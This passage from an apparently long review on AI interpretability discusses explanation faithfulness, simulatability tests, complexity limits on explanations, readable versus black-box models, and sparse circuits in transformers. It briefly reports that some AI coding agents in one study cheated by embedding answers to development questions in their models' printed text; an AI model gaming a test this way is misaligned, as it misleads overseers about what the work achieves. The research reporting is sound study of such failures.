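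Those participants saw the model's real coefficients. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an explanation is partly wrong. Their 200 participants looked at curves and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. A highlighted stretch of each curve showed where the decisive peak or valley was supposed to be. The highlight overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the groups correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the AI's decisions, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive. Some participants stayed near chance even with fully correct highlighting, and nobody scored above 75% with 70% or 55% overlap.

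Some participants who predicted the AI's output well described the wrong rule when asked what it used, so predicting a model's output doesn't prove that a reader understands the model. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Readers of an unfaithful explanation therefore can't rely on their feeling that they understand it. The explanations in this study were highlights, not simplified models, and didn't come from a real network, but this let Baer and colleagues set the exact degree of error.

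### Tests with language models

Because studies with people are slow, some researchers use a language model as the reader. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads an explanation of a classifier, sees some of the classifier's predictions, and predicts its outputs on new inputs. The accuracy of the language model's predictions is the simulatability score. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) instead uses three language models to rate formulas, and methods that produce deeply nested expressions score lowest. Ratings are weaker evidence than prediction accuracy because they record impressions that aren't checked against actual outputs.

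Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, wrote 200 questions to measure how readable a fitted model is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, is given only the model's printed form and answers questions such as which feature matters most, what the model outputs for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. It answered 69% of the held-out questions correctly for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, the most accurate of the existing methods. Even for a linear formula with three features, GPT-4o could compute outputs but failed to work backwards from an output to an input, although the formula contained everything it needed.

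Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents invent new kinds of model to be both accurate and readable by this test. One result, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN and passed 71% of the questions. But some agents cheated by writing answers to the 43 development questions into the printed text. Their models scored lower on the 157 questions the agents had not seen. Scores were similar with other language models as readers (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85), but Singh and colleagues did not test whether people find the same models readable.

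HingeEBM's printed equation also differs from the function that makes its predictions. The equation gives each feature a single overall slope, while the function is more precise and its slopes can change. The software presents this simplified equation as the model itself. The test takes some of its correct answers from running the real function, so a badly wrong equation would lose points, but only on inputs that the questions cover.

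### Recovering a formula from its explanation

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, directly test whether a description in words matches a formula. Their method has five levels of detail, from the overall trend, through the individual terms and their directions, to a full account of every term. A language model first explains the formula at the least detailed level. A second copy of the model sees only this explanation and tries to reconstruct the formula. A program compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs and accepts the explanation if the largest difference is within 2% of the target's standard deviation. Otherwise, the process repeats at the next level.

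Of 250 runs on five datasets, 84% produced an explanation that passed. Of these successful runs, 63% needed little detail and stopped at the second level. Formulas with more nodes tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.28), partly because of randomness in the language models. On four of the five datasets, the level of detail needed varied more between repeated attempts at one formula than between different formulas.

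Passing shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the formula, but not that a person would find it easy to understand. An explanation that recited the formula in words would pass. The second level requires only terms and directions, but nobody could recover several coefficients this precisely from directions alone, so many of the texts that passed at that level presumably also gave the numbers. Mayrhuber and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people.

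The check also tests only whether the explanation matches the formula. On one dataset, the search always returned the formula *x*₁*x*₂, which fitted the data with an R² of 0.997, and every explanation of it passed, although the true relation also involves *x*₀ and *x*₃. On another dataset, the formulas fitted the data badly (R² of 0.12 to 0.30), but 90% of the runs passed. If a formula replaces part of a network, the explanation can therefore match the formula perfectly even when the formula misrepresents the network.

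### What a checker needs besides readability

Someone who checks a model by reading a simplified version needs good reason to believe that the simplified version behaves like the model in use. The strongest reason is that they are the same model. Otherwise, the checker needs evidence that the two match in the ways that matter for the question being asked. For example, agreement on a test set can't show that the model in use never behaves in a certain way.

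Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and a formula that leaves out the applicant's age matches the network's decisions on 99% of past applications. A reader can see that the formula ignores age, but the network may still use age in the other 1% of cases. The network may even use age in every decision, if the formula matches those decisions through something that rises with age, such as years of employment. A more direct test is to change only the age on a set of applications and check whether the network's decisions change.

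Reading the simplified model can still help a checker decide what to test. Gao and colleagues saw that their bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal. When they tested the unpruned network on long nested lists, it closed them with one bracket instead of two.

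## Whether a simpler model must be less faithful or less accurate

Simplifying a network may make it less faithful to the original, less accurate, or both. A formula that predicts better than the network it came from is less faithful but more accurate. A readable model trained from scratch has no original to be faithful to, so only its accuracy is in question. Part of the question about fidelity can be settled mathematically, but whether readable models are less accurate than unreadable ones is an empirical question whose answer depends on the data.

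### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

Rao applies Kolmogorov complexity to the models themselves. A model's complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. If *M* is the original and *S* a simplified model, the least error achievable at complexity *k* is

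ε(*k*) = the smallest error of *S* relative to *M*, over all *S* with *K*(*S*) ≤ *k*

where the error can be the average or the worst case. Allowing longer programs can only lower ε(*k*) or leave it unchanged, and it reaches zero by *k* = *K*(*M*), since the shortest program for *M* then qualifies.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any *S* whose complexity is lower than *K*(*M*) by more than a constant must differ from *M* on at least one input. If *S* matched *M* everywhere, the shortest program for *S* would also compute *M*, so *K*(*M*) could not be larger than *K*(*S*). This contradicts the assumption that *K*(*S*) is smaller.

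The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of *K*, and its practical importance depends on the size of *K*(*M*), which may be far smaller than the file of weights. For Mozer and Smolensky's small network, 16 bits (one per possible input) and a short lookup program describe its behaviour completely, however many weights it has. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, an engineer can merge them and add their outgoing weights without changing any output. No program can compute *K* in general, so someone who has removed half of a network's weights can't use the theorem to find out whether the outputs had to change.

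The guaranteed difference may also be limited to a single input. Suppose *S* is a simple model that takes strings of 1,000 bits, and *M* gives the same output as *S* except on one randomly chosen string. A program for *M* must encode that string, which takes about 1,000 bits, so *M* is much more complex than *S*. That one input could still matter to a checker, for instance if the string were a password that unlocks hidden behaviour.

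Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero whenever *k* is below *K*(*M*), but this is false if the models differ only on inputs that never occur. Rao's lower limit on the worst-case error is the smallest possible distance between *M*'s output and any other output. This means at least one changed answer for a classifier, but the limit is zero for outputs that vary continuously. The limit does not grow in either case as the gap in complexity widens.

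Some functions can't be explained briefly without large errors. Rao considers a function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to each possible input, and argues that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated, because a program that stores three quarters of the table and answers 0 for the rest is wrong on only about an eighth. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, because there are too few programs that short for one to match a random table closely by luck. A trained network that handles new inputs well is different from a random table, because it must have picked up regularities, and regularities make short programs possible.

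Rao also treats *K* as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, but a short program can be unreadable, such as one that prints the digits of π. One page of code could generate training examples from a formula, train a network on them from a fixed random seed, and run the result. *K*(*M*) is then at most one page, but a reader would learn very little from that page about how the network behaves.

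### Input dimension and local explanations

Rao also estimates how long an explanation must be to achieve a given error. These results assume that the original is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most *L* times the distance the input moves. For *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, Rao divides the input space into a grid with *m* cells per side and gives every cell the original's output at its centre. No point is farther than √*d*/(2*m*) from the nearest centre, so the error is at most *L*√*d*/(2*m*). With *L* = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, two inputs need 8 cells per side, or 64 in total. Ten inputs need 16 cells per side, or about 1.1 trillion in total.

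This proves that a table of that size is enough, not that it is necessary. A function that returns its first input unchanged is Lipschitz in any number of dimensions, and its formula has one symbol, so Rao's matching lower limit can't hold for every Lipschitz function. Some Lipschitz functions do need descriptions that grow exponentially with *d*, as counting arguments prove, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Rao's more hopeful result is that the relevant dimension is that of the data. If inputs with 1,000 coordinates all lie on a ten-dimensional surface, halving the permitted error multiplies the size of the table by about 2¹⁰, not 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

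A local explanation only has to match the original model near one input. A global explanation already does this, so a local one can't be harder to find. Rao makes the much stronger claim that the required length grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. The proof holds when the neighbourhood is so small that the output can't change by more than the permitted error. A single number is then enough, but readers learn very little from an explanation such as "the output here is about 0.7". For larger neighbourhoods, the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each of many small regions, but Rao doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

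### The regulatory impossibility theorem

From these results Rao derives a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. The proof assumes that unrestricted capability lets *K*(*M*) grow without limit, and that people can understand any program up to a fixed length and none beyond it. Once *K*(*M*) passes that length, some error is certain. Rao must also show that the error becomes substantial as the gap between the two widens, but the lower limit Rao cites for this does not grow with the gap.

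The proof therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that, if people can't understand programs above a certain length, no explanation they understand will match a more complex model on every input. As Rao points out, a law that requires "full explainability" of such a model is impossible to satisfy. A law that permits a stated error on stated inputs may not be. Rao also suggests that the transparency and accuracy duties in the EU's AI Act may contradict each other for complex models, but the theorem doesn't establish this. These objections don't affect Rao's recommendation that regulators specify, for each purpose, the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable kind of explanation.

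Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that also takes the model's performance into account. Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability the model gives to the true answer *y* for the input *x*, and let *C*(*y*|*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. On average over inputs and answers, and ignoring a constant and some logarithmic terms,

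−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + length of the explanation in bits ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*)

The idea comes from data compression. A completely faithful explanation lets its reader reconstruct the model's probabilities *Q*, and about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) further bits are then enough to pick out the true answer *y*. The explanation and these bits together describe *y*, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest description of *y*. A good model needs few further bits, so if the true answers have no short description, the explanation must be long.

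The limit is weak when answers are short. A program can always print *y* outright, so *C*(*y*|*x*) never exceeds the length of *y* by more than a constant. For a classifier with ten labels, that length is about four bits, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. For a long text or an image, it could be thousands or millions of bits. The theorem also applies only to explanations that reproduce the model's probabilities to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They add that complete faithfulness may still be achievable where people will accept a less capable substitute for the original.

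### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using a readable model instead of a black box for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, and argues that readable models are often just as accurate. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that people use alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the original.

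A perfect explanation would make the original redundant as a predictor, but such an explanation could still exist, because the same function can have both an unreadable form and a readable one. Rudin would call the original interpretable in that case, but someone still has to find the readable form. A 10% disagreement between the two models also doesn't justify general distrust by itself, because a user who has both can run them on the case at hand and see whether their outputs differ.

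Comparing a simplified model's outputs with the original's doesn't reveal which features the original uses. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. If so, the linear model misled readers about COMPAS, even though it predicted the scores fairly well.

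Rudin's evidence on accuracy includes a model found by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is limited evidence about complex models, because Rudin also reports that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted credit default as well as black boxes did, and one of the readable models won a prize.

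Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin and colleagues predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved performance significantly.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either rule could change which model an organization deploys, but neither would help someone audit a network that stays in use.

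### The Rashomon set

Rudin's reason for expecting accurate readable models in many fields is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achieved:

*R*(ε) = all models *f* with error(*f*) ≤ error(*f**) + ε

Here *f** is the best model in the model class, and ε is a margin the analyst chooses. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, calls the size of this set the Rashomon volume and gives conditions under which the set must contain simple models.

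Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, summarizes the reasoning. Suppose that every function in a complex class, such as high-degree polynomials, has a simpler function within a distance δ of it. Suppose also that the Rashomon set, which is the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, contains some function and everything within δ of it. The set must then contain a simple function close to that central one. If the set contains several such balls of radius δ that don't overlap, it contains at least one simple model for each.

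Noise makes the set of models that perform about equally well large. In a noisy problem, the inputs don't determine the answer, as when two people with identical records behave differently after release from prison. Noise makes the measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class, and a larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well.

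*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the same data to look for signs of a large Rashomon set without calculating its volume. If the algorithms perform similarly, the set is probably large and a simple model may do as well, although this is a correlation and not a proof. Rudin finds an early case in Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect and believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Hoadley, of Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that models with 27 to 36 characteristics had the same test performance, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

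The theory doesn't guarantee fidelity, since equally accurate models can disagree on many inputs. A rule list from the same Rashomon set as a network could replace the network with little loss of accuracy and still often predict differently from it.

### Images and language

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a model can keep gaining accuracy by becoming more complex, and the Rashomon set (the models with close to the best accuracy) may be small. This explanation fits tasks with a definite answer better than it fits language modelling. The next word of a text is uncertain even to a perfect predictor, yet large networks predict it far better than any readable model does. Noise is therefore not enough to ensure that a simple model can match a complex one. The argument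 also depends on there being a class of simple models that comes close to the complex class, and nobody has found one for language.

Rudin's examples of readable image networks compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, such a network may find that the bird's head and throat resemble those of a clay-coloured sparrow, and then add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of a deep network, and the earlier layers, which turn pixels into the features being compared, are as hard to read as before, so a user can see which parts were matched but not why they were rated as similar.

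### Tabular data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as income or age. The usual readable alternative to a neural network for such data is a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over time.

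Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, are a harder comparison for readable models than neural networks are. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that they generally beat deep networks on tabular data, and that GAMs lose accuracy where the outcome depends on combinations of several features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. It does show that the choice among them matters. Explainable boosting machines (a kind of GAM) and symbolic regression consistently led at predicting numbers, but no method consistently led at classification.

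Since then, tabular foundation models have raised the standard for accuracy. These large networks are trained once on many tables, then take a new table's labelled rows as context, much as a language model takes a prompt. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared them with readable models on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

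| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³, local linear rules | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Rudin's claim roughly holds against boosted trees. The explainable boosting machine is at most 2.0 points behind CatBoost, and on one collection it is slightly ahead. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression trails TabICLv2 by 5.9 to 10.8. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 rows, so the gaps may differ on larger tables. Opaque foundation models also lead the benchmark results in *TabAbax* (2026). In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex networks had made no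 progress on many noisy problems because they couldn't, but the newest ones have made modest progress on tables in general.

TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues developed, recovers most of the difference, but only by relying on the opaque model. It first fits one linear rule to TabICLv2's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2's internal representation to select up to 400 similar training rows, and fits a linear correction to the shared rule's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two rules, so the combined coefficients show exactly how each feature contributed to the score. They don't show how the features influenced the choice of similar rows, so a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the result. On ten of the datasets, the shared rule alone was right on 76.1% of cases, compared with 89.9% after the corrections,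 so using one rule for every case would lower accuracy there by about 14 percentage points.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes a similar compromise. Its models predict by taking a weighted average of the training labels, so a user can see which past cases counted and by how much, but an opaque network computes the weights. On 55 datasets, three versions reached 82.8% to 82.9%, against 83.1% for a single copy of the foundation model they build on and 83.3% for an ensemble. The gap looks larger in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, where two versions trailed the newer TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.7 points.

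### Compressing terabytes into a paragraph

No readable model competes with large language models, so anyone checking one has to study the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people understand, but AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that this can work. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the commentary argues, engineers could have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. A summary could keep the main patterns, but it would lose the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often where the dangers are. The commentary quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could recognize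 pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

The comparison of sizes overstates the difficulty, because the size of a file of weights is only an upper limit on *K*(*M*), give or take a constant, and people can understand things that don't fit in a paragraph. Engineers work on programs with millions of lines by reading one part at a time and trusting the description of the rest. But a 500-page book holds about a megabyte of text, so a terabyte is equivalent to a million such books, and an explanation a thousand times shorter would still fill a thousand of them.

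A better reply is that an explanation doesn't have to cover all of a network's behaviour at once. The shortest program that matches a network on a limited set of inputs can be far shorter than *K*(*M*), and Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks has just 12 nodes. Rao and Suzuki and Wang draw the same advice from their theorems. The commentary favours explaining high-level properties, such as honesty, through patterns of activity across many neurons, without tracing individual circuits.

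Narrow explanations can fail when the task changes. The commentary cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the network must have been involved too. Explanations of a few selected tasks also can't answer broad questions, such as whether a model ever writes malicious code, because the answer depends on its response to every possible prompt.

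## Training networks with few weights and extracting their circuits

In an ordinary language model, each neuron has thousands of connections and takes part in many computations, so the circuits researchers find are usually too tangled to understand. Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks, which have very few connections, expecting each task to end up in its own small circuit, and then searched for those circuits. A sparse network predicts text less accurately than a dense one with the same layers and width, and the extracted circuit may not work the way the sparse network does.

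### Keeping only the largest weights

The networks are small transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code they had generated with two versions of GPT-4. At each training step, a standard optimizer adjusts every weight, including those at zero. The program then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and two entries are kept, those are 0.9 and −0.7. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

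Gao and colleagues start training with all weights in use and steadily reduce the number to its target over the first half of training. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. They also limit the activations, though much less severely, by keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network. They keep one dense table of how strongly each token predicts the next. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs of tokens.

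Methods that rewrite activations as sparse features make each feature active only occasionally, but a feature may still interact with many others. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that limiting the weights is a straightforward way to guarantee few interactions, but that it comes at a "terrible cost" in training.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

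Each of the 20 test tasks asks the network to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one task, a variable's name should precede `.add` if the variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string. For every task, a search looks for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well, with all other nodes fixed at their average activation over the training text. The search minimizes

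task loss + *λ* × number of nodes kept

where *λ* sets the price of a node. The task loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. The usual target, 0.15, corresponds to a typical probability of 86%.

An on-off switch is hard to optimize because a tiny change in its setting usually has no effect, which leaves no way to tell which direction to adjust it. Gao and colleagues give each node a number between −1 and 1 and keep the node if the number is positive. When they calculate how to adjust these numbers, they treat the switch as a smooth S-shaped curve. After the search, they change the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss.

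The network's own weights stay fixed, but the procedure also fits one scale and one shift to the final scores because pruned networks often give badly calibrated probabilities. Gao and colleagues write that they don't know whether this step is principled in general. A larger scale can turn a weak preference for the correct token into a strong one, so part of a circuit's low task loss may come from the adjustment.

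### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense network that predicted ordinary Python code equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse network's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense network's. In the reverse test, they removed a circuit's nodes and left everything else in place, and performance on the task collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in the circuit that closes strings as both sufficient and necessary.

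Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a network with a fixed total number of weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider network has more places to put those weights, so it can express more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

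Gao and colleagues also measured readability by replacing each node's activation with a switch between two values and checking whether the circuit still worked. If it does, a reader only has to explain when a node is on, not how strongly it activates. Networks with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although their circuits were larger.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for dense multiplication, compared with about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialized hardware could not close it, because such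 hardware would need extra wiring to route each weight individually.

The other obstacle is size, as Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems. Sparse training is therefore not a way to build a readable replacement for a leading language model, so its value for auditing depends on what researchers can learn about large dense networks from small sparse ones.

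### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the closing mark uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in a much later layer. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, then uses those weights to combine the tokens' contents, called values.

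1. One neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The last token therefore gives most weight to the opening mark and very little to the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copies it to the last token. A positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

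In this account, the query never varies. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full range of training text, not just on the task. The network's loss rose by 0.000026 per token when they fixed the query at a constant, and by 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant therefore misses about 18% of the query's effect on loss, so the query must do something else on other text.

Gao and colleagues also examined what the nodes do outside the task. Throughout the training text, one output of the attention head is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this output as an especially clean example, but some other nodes in the circuit respond to more than one thing.

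### Counting brackets

A flat list in Python closes with one bracket, and a list inside a list closes with two. The network has to keep track of the depth, and it does so with an average. A channel in the third attention layer responds to opening brackets. The head that reads it gives every earlier token the same weight, so its output is roughly

depth signal ≈ opening brackets so far / tokens so far

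A head in a later layer turns this signal into a decision. Above a threshold, it raises the score of the double bracket.

Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in ten tokens, which gives a signal of 0.1, and a short nested list has two in ten, which gives a signal of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its signal falls to 0.05, below that of the flat list, and the circuit implies that the network will close it with only one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit and then observed it in the unpruned network. The circuit also implies the opposite mistake. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the network closed the list with two brackets.

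These predictions are stronger evidence of fidelity than a low task loss because they concern inputs that the search never used. However, the long-list attack also worked on dense networks of similar ability, so its success alone doesn't show that this particular circuit is responsible. The sparse network's errors also varied with the strength of the channel that carries the depth signal, which is more specific evidence.

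Gao and colleagues could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type from there.

### Bridges to dense models

A sparse network trained from scratch doesn't show how any dense network already in use works. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one with the same number of layers. Before every attention and MLP layer, they placed a bridge made of an encoder that translates dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that translates them back.

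Besides predicting text, the sparse network and its bridges must meet two requirements. The bridges must translate each network's activations into close approximations of the other's. A run that starts in one network, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other must also give nearly the same probabilities as the dense network alone, as measured by KL divergence. A run could cross back and forth many times, but training covers only runs with a single crossing.

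The researchers then used the sparse network to edit the dense one. One sparse channel distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the networks a string that opened with a double mark and moved this channel towards the value it would have after a single mark. When they sent the change across the bridge to the dense network, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which must end in a colon. After `return True`, the edit made the dense network more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

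The edits show that the dense network contains information corresponding to these sparse channels, but not that it computes this information in the same steps. The training also rewards bridges whose translations work in the dense network, so some success is expected. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged networks on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does.

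Another approach starts from the dense model's weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* provides code that rewrites a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones and treats the coordinates between them as the units of a circuit. The code covers all 48 dense weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in models with up to 3 billion weights.

### Circuits for a nonsense task

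*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with two-layer networks trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two tasks about pronouns, sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then tested whether they worked like the networks they came from.

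One pronoun task uses prompts such as "when rita went to the woods," where the next word should be "she". About ten nodes are enough to do this well. Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that the answer was "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. There was no reason for the network to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the new answer a probability of around 95%.

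A search can do this because it has so many circuits to choose from. A network with 10,000 nodes has about 4 × 10⁸⁷ possible subsets of 30 nodes. The nonsense circuit is partly real, since the network presumably does represent whether a name is male or female, and the search only has to connect that information to the wrong words. It also needed three times as many nodes as the real circuit, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. But the result means a small circuit with low task loss may perform a computation that the full network never does.

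Even circuits for the real tasks could work differently from the full network. When the full network predicts the pronoun, one attention head gives most of its weight to the name. In the circuit, the same head spreads its weight evenly over all the words. The circuit still works because it keeps only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. A reader of the circuit would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to locate the name.

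Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuit and the full network. One was negative on women's names in the circuit but positive on men's names in the full network. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full network, so it can't help the full network predict the punctuation.

### Circuits that fail on same-gender prompts

The prompts in the other pronoun task have two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the next word should be the pronoun for the first person named. Drori extracted circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on those prompts either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

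| First name | Second name | Correct word | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full network was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first name, though the second may have some influence. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs followed only the second rule and gave the correct word almost no probability on same-gender prompts. Others generalized much better, although every run used the same network, task and settings.

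Including same-gender prompts in the search would probably remove these circuits. But someone would have to think of the distinction first, and anyone who already knew which inputs separate the possible rules could test the full network directly on those inputs.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Drori's results don't prove that Gao and colleagues' circuits are unfaithful. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later judged that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on the post was surprised, because their own team had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The two studies also used different text, tasks and depths of network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how faithfully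 a circuit reproduces a model can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

Gao and colleagues don't regard their circuits as fully faithful. The circuits don't consistently pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation, which replaces nodes outside the circuit with their average values. Causal scrubbing requires that these nodes be replaceable by any value they take on real text, and that values that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable. In early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

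### How LayerNorm lets a few nodes replace many

Ablating most nodes reduces the divisor in LayerNorm, which amplifies the remaining nodes. Drori found this effect in the sparse networks, where pruning shrank the vector entering the final normalization.

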